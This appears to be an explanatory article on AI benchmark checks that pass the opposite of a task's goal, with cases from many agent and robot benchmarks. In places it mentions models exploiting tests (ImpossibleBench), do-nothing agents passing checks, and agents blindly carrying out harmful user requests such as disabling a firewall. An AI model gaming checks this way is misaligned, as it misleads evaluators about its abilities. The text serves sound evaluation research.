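# Benchmark tasks whose checks test the opposite of the goal: finding them, correcting them, and auditing tasks against their checks

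## What does it mean for a check to test the opposite of what a task asks?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks that are marked automatically. Researchers give each task to an AI system, then run a program called a check, which returns pass or fail. Checks are also called graders, verifiers or evaluators. The share of passes is the system's score, which developers often report when they release a model. Checks can contain mistakes. Many of these make a check somewhat too strict or too lenient, but some make it inverted, meaning that it passes work that did the reverse of what the task asked and fails work that did exactly what the task asked.

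### The parts of a task

Suppose a benchmark task gives an AI system a folder of four backup files, made on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, with the instruction "Delete the old backups, keep the newest." The computer and its four files are the environment, and the check is a short script that inspects the folder afterwards. The task's author will often add a reference solution, here a command that removes the three older files, to show that the task is possible and that the check accepts at least one correct answer. Many real tasks have the same parts. Harbor's *Overview*, part of the documentation for a framework that runs such tests, describes a task as a directory with an instruction, an environment, a solution and tests.

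Most of the systems under test are agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes between the transcript of a run, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, in the backup task, the agent's closing message doesn't matter if Thursday's file is gone.

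Five families of benchmarks recur in the literature on faulty checks:

- SWE-bench gives an agent an issue from a real software project and runs the tests of the original fix, as Dan, Da and colleagues explain in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026); SWE-bench Verified is its human-screened subset and SWE-Bench Pro a harder successor.
- Terminal-Bench sets technical jobs at a command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source, and marks them with a test script.
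- tau-bench puts the agent in customer service for an airline or a shop, and compares the final database with a target state, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).
- WebArena sets tasks in a web browser, with checks on the page reached, the text of the answer or the data behind the site.
- OSWorld has the agent operate a whole desktop computer, and its scripts afterwards inspect files, settings and databases.

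### Strict, lenient and inverted checks

Let x be the outcome of a run. Let G(x) be 1 if x meets the intended goal, meaning what the task's author wanted, and 0 otherwise. Let E(x) be 1 if x passes the check and 0 otherwise. In a sound task, G(x) = E(x) for every x. Dan and colleagues likewise define a valid task as one where a solution passes if and only if it satisfies the instruction.

Now let a be the share of good outcomes that the check fails, and b the share of bad outcomes that it passes. Then

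J = 1 − a − b.

J is also the pass rate among good outcomes minus the pass rate among bad ones. Medical statisticians call it Youden's index, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for judging diagnostic tests. For example, the textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* calculates a J of 0.83 for mammography in a study of 122,355 women. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies the index to the checks that reward language models during training. In that paper, a J of 1 means a perfect check, 0 means a check no better than chance, and anything below 0 means a check that is "inverted or anti-informative".

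We can compute it from twenty imagined runs of the backup task. In ten good runs, the agent keeps Thursday's file and deletes the other three. In four of these, it also leaves a small log of what it deleted, which the instruction doesn't forbid. The other ten runs are bad. In five of them, the agent keeps Thursday's file but leaves old backups behind. In the other five, it loses Thursday's file, either by emptying the folder or by sorting the dates in the wrong order.

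| Version of the check | Passes a run if | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | the three old files are gone and Thursday's is present | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Too strict | the folder holds Thursday's file and nothing else | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Too lenient | Thursday's file is present | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inverted | Thursday's file is gone | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The sign of J determines whether better agents get higher or lower scores. If an agent reaches the goal in a share p of its runs, its expected pass rate is b + J × p, provided that the check errs at the same rates for every agent. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives the same expression for a single response. Under the lenient check, agents with p = 0.2 and p = 0.9 have expected pass rates of 60% and 95%. These scores are too high and too close together, but the better agent still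 scores higher. Under the inverted check, the same agents have expected pass rates of 40% and 5%. Rad and colleagues found that the sign of J also matters in training. When they rewarded a small model for Python programs and deliberately corrupted the rewards, its accuracy improved when J was above 0 and declined when J was below 0.

The inverted check in the table has a J of −0.5 rather than −1 because it also fails the half of the bad runs that kept Thursday's file, the newest backup, but got the task wrong in another way. An obvious remedy is to swap pass and fail. This turns a into 1 − a and b into 1 − b, so J changes sign and keeps its size. *Binary diagnostic tests* makes the same point for medicine, where relabelling the results of a harmful test makes it useful. But the swapped backup check is still unsound, because it passes every run in which Thursday's file is present, including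 those bad runs. This makes it identical to the lenient check one row up.

J also depends on which runs are measured. If the agents are cautious and their only mistake is sometimes leaving old backups behind, they never lose Thursday's file, and the inverted check fails every run, good or bad. Then a is 1, b is 0 and J is 0, so the check looks useless rather than inverted, even though its script has not changed. It therefore seems better to define inversion by the outcomes a check would pass and fail than by a J measured on a particular set of agents.

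Published benchmarks contain many strict and lenient checks for comparison. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited simulated robot tasks. In a lenient example, the task is to shake a bottle, but the check passes as soon as the robot lifts it 3 cm off the table. In a strict example, the task is to pick up two bottles, one with each arm, but the check fails the robot unless both bottles are also at the centre of the table. Both checks accept the scripted demonstration that came with the task, so testing a check against a reference solution confirms its result for one outcome and reveals little about the others. An OSWorld task, to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history, has a check more like the lenient backup check. *OSGuard* (2026) added unrelated entries to that history and had to add conditions to the original check so that it would fail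 an agent that deleted those too.

A check can pass the opposite of the goal without being inverted, because an inverted check must also fail correct answers. In a budget task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, the agent must tell each manager what some equipment costs in total and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, wrote replies that gave the right totals but reversed the verdicts on the budget. These replies got full credit, as a correct reply would, because the check tests only the totals. On the question of whether the budget suffices, a is 0, b is 1 and J is 0, so the check does not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

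### Inversion in one corner

The reversals described so far affect every good outcome of a task. A check can also be reversed for only a specific class of outcomes and give correct verdicts on all others.

Suppose the instruction is instead "delete backups more than thirty days old", and the benchmark generates many versions of the folder with different dates, but the check's author wrote "thirty days or more" in the code. The check is then wrong only in versions with a file exactly thirty days old, where it fails an agent that correctly keeps the file and passes one that wrongly deletes it. If ten of a hundred runs include such a file, and half the runs in each group are good and half bad, the check gets those ten backwards and the other ninety right. Both a and b are then 5/50, or 0.1, so J is 0.8 across all hundred runs, which is nearly the figure for mammography, even though it is −1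 within the ten.

RuleArena Tax, a benchmark that asks models to work out how much tax a person owes, had a very similar fault. On one line of the form, the taxpayer subtracts one amount from another and enters zero if the result is zero or less. The program that computes the reference answers left out that last step. In a case that Xiao and Cai trace through, the subtraction gives −1,090 dollars. A model that follows the form enters 0, calculates that the taxpayer owes 703 dollars, and fails, because the reference answer is a refund of 387 dollars, the figure a model would reach by ignoring the rule. Restoring the missing step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. This kind of fault seems to arise easily with thresholds. Anthropic mentions tasks by the evaluation group METR in which agents were told to reach a stated score but failed if they did not exceed it.

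A good average is therefore weak evidence that a check isn't reversed in some cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes a similar argument about test suites that accept too much. These suites still separate right from wrong on average, with J well above 0, but the reward they give for real bugs is concentrated on particular, predictable tasks. Gupta and Joshi draw a related distinction between random errors, which don't depend on the response's properties, and systematic errors, which do. Local inversion is systematic, so rerunning the task in the backup example or averaging over more agents would not remove it.

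### Impossible tasks and disputed goals

An impossible task can produce the same scores as a task with an inverted check. If the environment denies the agent permission to delete anything, no run can reach G(x) = 1, and even the best agent scores zero, as it would under the inverted backup check. But the check may be correct here, since every outcome it fails is bad, and a is undefined because there are no good outcomes. With an inverted check, good outcomes exist and agents reach them, but the check fails them. The reversal is also sometimes deliberate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the instruction, so that any pass shows a model exploiting the tests.

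Some tasks are harder to classify because their goal is itself in doubt. G(x) depends on someone deciding what counts as success. Song and colleagues leave this to a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene, and Anthropic suggests that a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Not every task meets that standard. In the airline part of tau3-bench, a later release in the tau-bench family, two tasks depend on the same clause of the airline's policy. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the release permits a workaround in one and refuses it in the other, and distinguishes them by what the simulated customer says, without clarifying the clause. Without those extra lines, one of the two checks would look inverted to any reader who had settled on a single meaning of the clause, but it would be more accurate to say that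 the policy does not determine G. Xiao and Cai note that when the visible rules and facts fail to support a stored answer, that alone does not make the opposite answer right.

### Task validity and outcome validity

The most common vocabulary for such faults comes from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). The checklist calls for both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity holds when an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when the check passes a run if and only if the run succeeds, which is E(x) = G(x) in the notation above. Task validity concerns the earlier step, from ability to G(x).

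An inverted check can leave task validity intact. An agent that can read dates and delete files still tidies the backup folder, and an agent that can't do those things doesn't. The inverted check harms only outcome validity, which requires that a run passes if and only if it succeeds. The strict backup check violates this only by failing successful runs, and the lenient one only by passing unsuccessful runs. The inverted check does both, since it fails all ten good runs and passes only runs that lost the newest backup. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which lists five conditions for counting a failed check against an agent, requires a check to be "discriminating", which the inverted check is not. A discriminating check fails the behaviour it names and passes what it should.

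In practice, the two kinds of validity are harder to separate. tau-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a shortcut, under task validity, but it could equally be called a failure of outcome validity, because the check can't tell a reasoned refusal from silence. The items that might expose an inverted check are also split between the two kinds. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* puts the verification of test cases under outcome validity, but puts the verification of stored answers and a solver that can complete every task under task validity. It doesn't list a reversed verdict as a separate fault. The closest item is a warning that checks that search an answer for a given phrase should handle negation, since a search for "refundable"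 also succeeds on "not refundable".

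## How does a task end up with such a check?

WAH-NL is a set of household chores for agents in a simulated home. Each task has an English instruction and a list of conditions that must hold at the end. Task 8 is a full inversion. Its instruction is to move the apple and the wine from the coffee table to the fridge, but its conditions require one apple and one wine on the coffee table. An agent that moves both to the fridge fails, while one that does nothing passes, as long as the apple and the wine start on the coffee table.

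*ReAcTree* (2025), a paper on how such agents plan, reports rewriting this instruction and three others by hand to make its evaluation reliable. In task 31, the check is too strict because it requires a water glass in the dishwasher that the instruction doesn't mention. In task 4, the instruction names the kitchen table but the conditions name the coffee table. Task 4 technically counts as inverted, because an agent that follows the instruction fails and one that picks the wrong table passes. But agents have little reason to pick the wrong table, so in practice nearly all of them fail. Task 8 is worse because the starting position wrongly passes, so even an idle or broken agent can pass. *ReAcTree* describes the four faults as wrong objects, missing items and the like, and doesn't comment on the reversal.

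The fault probably comes from the order in which people wrote the task's parts. WAH-NL adds English instructions to an older benchmark, Watch-And-Help, whose goals were lists of conditions. Someone who mistook the conditions for the starting position could easily have written this instruction. *ReAcTree* treats the conditions as the intended goal and changes the instruction to ask for the apple and the wine on the coffee table. Many other documented cases seem to have a similar history, in which people wrote two parts of a task separately and nobody compared them closely.

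### Targets that agents must overshoot

Some tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark asked agents to reach a stated score but failed them unless they exceeded it. The benchmark estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, METR discovered the fault itself. Claude models got worse results because they followed the instruction, while models that ignored the stated target did better.

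Whether this is an inversion depends on what the target meant. The check passes only scores above the stated target. If the instruction meant "reach at least the target", the check is wrong only in failing runs that score exactly the target. If it meant "get to the target and stop", the check is fully inverted, because it fails every run that did as asked and passes only runs that overshot. Anthropic's remark that models did better by ignoring the goal fits the second reading, but it could also fit the first.

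A check that is wrong only when the score is exactly t can still affect many runs. The instruction gives agents a reason to aim for t, and an agent that stops as soon as it gets there will often land exactly on it, whereas random scores hardly ever would. The fault therefore mostly affects the agents that follow instructions most closely, and their low scores look like a lack of ability.

A wrong threshold does not always reverse a check. WorkArena++, a benchmark of office software tasks, asks agents to schedule a series of requests with at most one hour between them. Xiao and Cai found that the check applies a limit of 24 hours, and confirmed that it passes a schedule with a two-hour gap. The check is too lenient but not reversed, because a schedule that keeps to the one-hour limit also passes.

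### Unchanged state counted as success

When a tau-bench agent should refuse a request, the target state is the unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

An agent that does nothing can outscore a real agent because it passes every task where the database should not change. Suppose these tasks make up 38% of the total, and a real agent correctly leaves the database alone in 60% of them. That gives it about 23 percentage points. If it also completes about a fifth of the remaining tasks, where it should grant the request, it scores about 35% overall. The do-nothing agent completes none of those and scores 38%. This check is too lenient rather than inverted, since an agent that looks up the fare rules and explains its refusal also passes.

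The case becomes an inversion when the agent should have granted the request. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reviews a run from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, in which a shop's customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without making either return. The run passed because the unchanged database matched the target and nothing else in the check required a return, but the expert reviewers judged it a failure. If the agent should have made the returns, the check is fully inverted, because a run that made them would have changed the database and presumably failed. If the shop's policy called for a transfer to a human, the check was right and the reviewers were wrong.

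### Checks that look at the wrong moment

In one group of WebArena tasks, the agent has to draft an email to a shop owner, through the shop's contact form, requesting a coupon for a given reason. The check reads the form's message field after the run. Sending the message empties the field, so an agent passes if it types the message and stops but fails if it sends it. Capable agents in 2024 sent the message unless prompted not to. An agent called SteP did well on these tasks because it was prompted not to click the submit button.

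The instruction is to draft an email, and a draft is normally unsent. On a literal reading, the check is sound and the agents that sent the message went beyond their instructions. The check looks fully inverted to anyone who assumes that the customer wants the coupon. Because the goal is disputed, it seems best to say that this case resembles inversion. The same mechanism would produce real inversions elsewhere, because when a correct action removes the evidence a check relies on, the check fails runs that finish the job and passes runs that stop just short of it.

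Reading the state too early usually has a milder effect. In the simulated robot benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, the check runs throughout the episode, and the benchmark records a success and ends the episode the first time the check passes. A robot can therefore get credit for a state it held only for an instant. When the researchers rescored the same policies with repaired checks, they let each run continue past that point. Stopping early makes a check too lenient but doesn't reverse it, since a robot that does the job properly also passes.

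A check can also be too strict because it looks in the wrong place. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of 165 WebArena tasks, lists the reasons reviewers could overturn a failure. One is that the agent had made the requested change to the site, but a rule that matched the text of its final answer did not detect the change.

Other faults in WebArena's original checks can look like inversion in a table of scores. Tasks 16 to 20 ask for both a driving time and a walking time. The benchmark stored these as two separate reference answers and compared the agent's whole reply with each. A reply with both stored times matched each answer only partly, and partial matches earned nothing. Every agent therefore scored zero, as could happen under an inverted check, but wrong answers failed too. In a few other tasks, the required text contained a typing error, such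 as "budge", presumably for "budget". An agent that corrected the spelling failed, and one that copied the error passed. This is a small, local inversion only if the user wanted correct spelling rather than an exact copy.

### Reference answers that break the stated rules

RuleArena Tax's check is locally inverted because the program that computes the final reference answers leaves out an "enter zero" step. Another program in the benchmark, which analyses the use of individual rules, applies the step. Xiao and Cai restored it and rescored 300 stored answers from each of three models.

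| Model | Passes before | Passes after | Newly passed | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 25 | 0 |

The fault lowered Gemma's score the most. Correcting it narrowed the gap between Gemma and Haiku from 14 tasks to 4, but the order of the three models stayed the same. Of the 61 answers that newly passed, 48 stated the rule, so in those cases the models had failed for following the form. One answer newly failed; it had passed before only because Haiku's other mistakes happened to cancel out and produce the faulty reference figure.

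tau2-bench has a starker example. In task 7, the customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and wants to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two that remain cost 402 and 306 dollars, so the agent answered 708. The check requires the reply to contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer was cancelling. Vaghasiya and colleagues report that the agent took all five expected actions and left the database in the expected state, and failed only on this figure. An agent that did the same work and then gave the wrong total would have passed. On the question of the total, the check is fully inverted.

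Repairing a check can also create an inversion. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, has a set of 96 tax questions with numerical answers. The scorer deletes the decimal point before it reads the amount, so it takes 259,487.13 dollars for nearly 26 million. It then accepts an amount p against a reference r if

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1.

The 0.1 is presumably added to r to avoid division by zero. When r is 0, an answer of exactly 0 gives |0 − 1| = 1 and fails. With the decimal point deleted, every other answer fails too, so no answer can pass the four questions whose correct answer is zero. Xiao and Cai point out that if only the decimal point is repaired, an answer of 0 still fails, but an answer of 0.10 gives |1 − 1| = 0 and passes. The check would then accept a tax bill of ten cents for someone who owes nothing, and reject the correct answer. The researchers therefore added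 a separate rule for zero. With both repairs, the three models went from 8 or 9 accepted answers to between 87 and 91.

### Issues that later discussion overtakes

A SWE-bench agent sees only the original text of an issue, but the tests come from the pull request, the code change that developers later made in response. In between, the developers may discuss the issue and change their minds.

*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) reviews the issues, discussions and code changes behind all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and finds a mismatch between issue and pull request in 68 of them (13.6%). The table groups the paper's categories by their likely effect on the check. Some tasks have more than one fault, so the counts total more than 68.

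| Mismatch | Tasks | Likely effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| The code change does more than the issue asks | 22 | Too strict |
| The code change is incomplete or adds new bugs | 30 | Too lenient, or inverted if a test expects the bug |
| Later discussion adds to the issue or revises it | 18 | Too strict, or inverted if the new demand contradicts the old |
| The code change builds on an earlier partial fix | 3 | None, but the task is easier than it looks |
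| The tests expect exact wording that the issue doesn't give | 1 | Too strict |

Most of these cases are therefore not inversions. In a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the issue describes one problem but the pull request fixes three, so an agent that solves the stated problem may fail tests for the other two. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the stated goal is an error message that names the missing columns, but the tests accept only one exact sentence and reject others that would have helped the user just as much.

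Inversion is possible in two smaller groups. In 12 of the 18 tasks in the third row, the person who reported the issue only supplied missing details in the discussion. In the other 6, the code change addresses a new problem raised in the discussion. Wang and colleagues note that when the maintainers revise the expected behaviour, an agent that follows the original text is working to an outdated requirement. It fails for doing what it was asked, and would pass only if it guessed the later decision. The check may well match what the project wanted, in which case the instruction is out of date.

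The other group contains 14 tasks whose code change introduced new bugs. Wang and colleagues warn that the tests may then record buggy behaviour as correct, so that an agent fails if it writes correct code and passes if it reproduces the bug. They don't count how often this happens, and many bugs in a code change will be in code that its tests never run. Counting both groups, at most about 20 tasks, or 4% of the benchmark, have inversions of this sort, and the true number is probably much lower.

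It is hard to identify the individual agents that the faulty checks put at a disadvantage, but the effect is visible in the overall results. Of the 34 tasks that none of the 131 agents on the leaderboard had solved, 14 (41%) were mismatched, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. When Wang and colleagues left out all 68 mismatched tasks, 84 of the 131 agents changed rank, mostly by one or two places.

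### Rewriting a task and keeping its check

Researchers often make new tasks by rewriting old ones, because the environment and the check already exist. If they keep the check, whether it tests the new goal depends on how that goal relates to the old one. For example, the correct check for the backup task requires the three old files to be gone and Thursday's to be present.

| New instruction | Outcomes that are now good | The old check becomes |
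|---|---|---|
| Clear out the outdated backups and leave the latest | the same as before | sound |
| Delete the old backups, keep the newest, and write a log of what you deleted | only some of the old ones | too lenient |
| Delete at least one old backup and keep the newest | the old ones and some others | too strict |
| Delete the newest backup and keep the old ones | none of the old ones | inverted |

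The last row follows from the definitions of a (the share of good outcomes that fail) and b (the share of bad outcomes that pass). If no outcome satisfies both the old goal and the new one, every good outcome fails and a is 1. Then J = 1 − a − b = −b, which is below 0 if any agent does the old task by mistake. If no agent does, J is 0 and the task just looks very hard. Any change to the required end state has this effect if the new state rules out the old one, even if the rewrite doesn't reverse the instruction.

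In LIBERO-PRO, the cause was a software error. LIBERO-PRO modifies LIBERO, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, to test whether robots understand their instructions or repeat movements memorised in training. In some variants, the developers changed the task and wrote the new instruction inside the task file. But according to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), the released evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which still had the old wording. The robot therefore received the old instruction, while the check tested the new task. The maintainers have acknowledged the error.

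Where the new goal excludes the old one, the check is fully inverted, because a robot that followed its instruction failed and a robot could pass only by doing something it had not been asked to do. In the variants that only paraphrased the instruction, the same error did not make the verdicts wrong, but the robots never saw the paraphrases they were supposed to be tested on.

The error also made it impossible to tell whether a robot was obeying its instruction or repeating a memorised movement. The researchers corrected the code and tested a robot model called π0.5. It succeeded 92% to 99% of the time on the original versions of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, but only 11% to 53% of the time on the versions with changed tasks, so the changed tasks are hard even with the corrected code. In one experiment, they changed where the robot had to put an object, and in all 30 runs it followed the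 movement it had learned for the old destination. With the uncorrected code, a robot that obeyed the instruction it received would have done the same and also scored zero. It is unclear how much the error changed the LIBERO-PRO scores that other researchers published.

One can also rewrite the instruction to match the check. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the code of OSWorld's checks and asked it to add to each instruction whatever its check tests but the instruction leaves unclear. One original instruction is to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a table, using his Google Scholar profile. The new version gives the exact file, the order of the six columns and which publication to list. With the rewritten instructions, the average success rate of an agent based on GPT-5 rose from 58% to 68%, and that of Claude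 Sonnet 4.6 from 70% to 73%.

Some of these rewrites made a task impossible, gave away the solution or added constraints that hurt the agent. To find them, the researchers had a model compare runs before and after each change. People then corrected some of the instructions by hand. Such errors are common in rewriting, and 60 of the 89 rewritten Terminal-Bench tasks in *No More, No Less* (2026) needed revision after human review.

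Fitting instructions to checks carries a further risk because it removes any disagreement between the two, even when the check is wrong. If the backup task has an inverted check, a model that writes the instruction from the check's code will tell agents to delete the newest backup. Agents will then pass, scores will go up, and nobody comparing the instruction with the check will find anything wrong. The higher scores in OSWorld are good evidence that unclear instructions had held agents back, but they can't show that the checks test what the original authors wanted.

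### Negated questions

Negating a question is the simplest way to reverse its goal. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which of four animals is a mammal, and only one is. If someone changes it to ask which is not a mammal, the other three answers become correct. With the old answer key, all three correct answers fail and the only wrong one passes, so a and b are both 1 and J is −1. A model that guesses at random is right 75% of the time but scores 25%. A model that overlooks the word "not" scores as well as it did on the original question, while a model that always answers the new question correctly scores zero.

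In this example, swapping pass and fail fully repairs the check, because every answer except the old right one is now right. In most agent tasks, as with the backup check, swapping them isn't enough, and the author has to decide again what a good outcome is.

ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, contains a real case of an answer key that doesn't account for an exclusion in the question. Two of its questions share a document and a story about Lucy, an employee who is going to a grievance meeting. One asks who can accompany her. The reference answers are a colleague, a trade union representative, a family member and an adviser from the Citizens Advice Bureau, a British charity. The other asks who else can go, apart from a colleague and her union representative, if the employer's policy allows it. Its reference answers are the same four, including the two that the question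 excludes.

Xiao and Cai conclude that only the family member and the adviser belong in the second list. A model that gives those two is correct but matches only part of the reference, while a model that ignores the exclusion matches all four names. ConditionalQA can give partial credit, so the better answer may score above zero, but the list of names still ranks the worse answer higher, even if neither gets a clear pass or fail. The two questions may have started from a common list of answers, although nothing in the data proves it.

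### Making a task impossible or unsafe

Safety researchers often take a benchmark of ordinary tasks and add a reason for the agent to hold back. The original check remains valid only if the agent should still finish the task.

*OSGuard* is a set of 45 such tasks, made by hand from 40 OSWorld tasks. It keeps every instruction and changes only the environment, for example by adding files that the agent must not overwrite. Every task can still be completed safely, so a good run must satisfy the original check and also respect the new constraints, as in the second row of the backup table. The original check alone would have been too lenient. An agent without extra safeguards completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and the other 37.8% unsafely, so the original OSWorld checks would have given it a perfect score.

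Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, used OSWorld's software to build BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks that an agent should question, refuse or carry out only in part. These tasks needed a different definition of success. In one, the user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, and in another, to improve the computer's security by disabling its firewall. An ordinary OSWorld check would inspect the file permissions or the firewall and pass the agent if it had made the change. That check would be fully inverted, because an agent that noticed the contradiction and stopped would fail.

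The researchers replaced such checks with a language model that judges each run. They added an explanation to every task so that the judge would know which behaviour was undesirable. Its verdicts agreed with people's in 93.75% of cases. The judge reports whether the agent intended to pursue the goal blindly and, under "Completion", whether it fully carried out the undesired action. The paper states that lower values are better for both.

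The name makes this easy to misread, because completing a task counts in an agent's favour in almost every other benchmark. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 have the highest Completion rates, at 57.7%, and Llama-3.2-11B has the lowest, at 17.7%. Someone who merged these figures with ordinary OSWorld scores would rank the models backwards, even though the judge's labels were correct. A safety benchmark can also record a success when the agent resists. A stored value of "true" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which convention the benchmark uses, and a program that combines results from several benchmarks can introduce an inversion even if none of the benchmarks contains one.

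Even when read in the right direction, the Completion rate can mislead. Llama-3.2-11B seems the safest of the nine models by Completion, but it showed the undesired intention in 88.8% of tasks. It usually failed to carry it out, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to limited ability. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of undesired intentions, at 63.3%, and a Completion rate of 38.9%. Also, no one can complete some of the impossible tasks, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk that is far too small, so a low Completion rate on them is little evidence of good judgement.

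### One model writing both the task and the check

Language models now generate whole tasks, including the instruction, the check and the reference solution. Using one model for all three prevents some mismatches between them, but if the model misinterprets its source material, the same error can appear in every part.

Suppose a model has to create a task from a recording of someone at a command line. The person lists the backups from newest to oldest and deletes all but the first. The model wrongly assumes that the list starts with the oldest. It writes an instruction to keep the oldest backup, a check that passes if Monday's file is the only one left, and a solution that deletes the other three. The instruction, check and solution all agree. Let G be the person's goal and G′ the goal as the model understood it. Then E(x) = G′(x) for every outcome x, so the task looks correct to anyone who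 hasn't seen the recording. It is inverted only relative to G, and only someone who goes back to the recording can find that out.

Real generated tasks differ from their sources in milder ways. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which generates tasks from terminal recordings, reports some in which the model mistook a side effect for the goal. Such a task may still be usable if it doesn't need to represent the original recording, because an agent that follows its instruction passes. The damage is greater when a person writes the instruction and the model writes only the check. If the model misreads the instruction, the check no longer matches it, and an agent that understands the instruction correctly fails.

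The same problem exists in ordinary programs that generate reference answers. OpenExempt is a benchmark about how much property people can protect from their creditors. For one car worth $8,200, it gives $4,450 as the most that one rule can protect, but its final answer protects the full $8,200 under that rule. Xiao and Cai reran the code for the $4,450 figure and got the published value. Rerunning a program can show that nobody has altered its output, but not that the program applies the rule correctly.

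Errors of this kind can also cancel out. In DeonticBench, a benchmark of legal rules, one reference program counts a taxpayer's dependent father twice and forgets the taxpayer herself. Each person is worth $2,000, so the total of $4,000 is correct and the program passes the benchmark's own test. Fixing only the double counting would lower the total to $2,000, which is wrong. A passing reference solution is therefore weak evidence that its author understood the rules.

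Mistakes in one generated part can then spread to later tasks. OpenExempt supplies the intermediate amounts as solved steps, and Xiao and Cai tested their effect on 69 cases, using a version of the question with explicit assumptions about who owns what. Haiku 5.5 answered 50 cases correctly with the published amounts, 68 with corrected amounts, and all 69 with none. GPT6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B answered 66 and 65 correctly with the published amounts, and both answered all 69 correctly with none. Most of Haiku's errors with the published amounts were in 19 cases, identified in advance, where treating those amounts as limits changes the result. It got 16 of them wrong. The final check was correct, so this isn't an inversion, but a model could do worse by trusting the amounts the benchmark supplied.

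One countermeasure is to divide the writing among separate model calls. In the system that *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses to create OSWorld tasks, one call prepares the starting environment, a second writes the check, and a third writes example outcomes. The third call must produce one successful result and several that are nearly right but break at least one requirement, and it isn't allowed to change the instruction or the check. If the second call misreads the instruction and the third doesn't, a good example will fail or a bad one will pass. This works less well if the same underlying model handles every call, because it may misread the same sentence in the same way each time. It doesn't help when the instruction itself misrepresents the source, since every later step takes the instruction as given.

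## How common are these mismatches, and what do they do to scores?

Nobody has measured how many benchmark tasks have inverted checks. Most audits count them together with checks that are too strict or too lenient, and few record whether a check contradicts its instruction or only requires something extra. The few that do find contradictions in a small share of tasks, but a single error in shared code can reverse the checks for a whole group of tasks.

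### Counts that separate contradictions from other faults

In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5 control simulated robots on three benchmarks, then read 413 of its failed runs. In 79 of them, the agent had done what it took the instruction to mean, but the check required something the instruction didn't state, such as pulling a drawer out by more than 140 mm. In another 19, the check contradicted the instruction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, gives the same two figures, and they match the totals from the detailed table in *OpenRUA*'s appendix. The other 315 failures came from undocumented behaviour of the machines, physical limits and the agent's own mistakes.

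Only some of the 19 contradictions are inversions:

- Nine come from a task to put the left of two identical moka pots on the stove. In the run that the paper illustrates, the agent checked which way was left in all seven camera views and put the left pot 1.2 mm from the centre of the burner. The check looks for the other pot, so it is inverted, and an agent that moved the wrong pot would have passed.
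- Eight come from a task where a mug 100 mm wide has to go into a slot 55 mm wide. This task is impossible rather than inverted.
- Two involve a "right drawer", which the check identifies from the robot's starting position. These may be inversions, or "right" may simply be ambiguous.

Of one agent's 413 failures, 9 to 11 (2% to 3%) involve an inverted check. The share of tasks with an inverted check is different. The nine moka pot failures all come from one task in LIBERO-PRO, where the agent attempted each of 80 task variants ten times and failed 104 of the 800 runs, so one variant in 80 has a check known to be inverted. The true number could be higher, because the researchers didn't review the runs that passed, and an agent passes an inverted check if it makes the mistake the check tests for.

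A review of every task gives a better estimate of how common mismatches are. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction and the check for all 42 tasks in RoboDojo, another robot benchmark. It found some disagreement in 20 tasks, mostly unstated rules and overly strict thresholds, and classed one as a contradiction. The SWE-bench Verified review described earlier also implies a low rate, at most about 20 of 500 tasks.

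Even these counts may miss inversions, because researchers classify faults by cause and inversion depends on outcomes. In a RoboDojo task called press_by_number, the check requires the robot to press a blue button exactly twice between two groups of red presses, a requirement the instruction never mentions. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the check to follow the instruction, a control program that had passed the original check in all 20 test layouts failed in all 20, while a program that had not learned the unstated rule passed more often. If the rewritten check is right, the original reversed the results for these two programs, even though it looks merely too strict.

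### Broader rates of wrong verdicts

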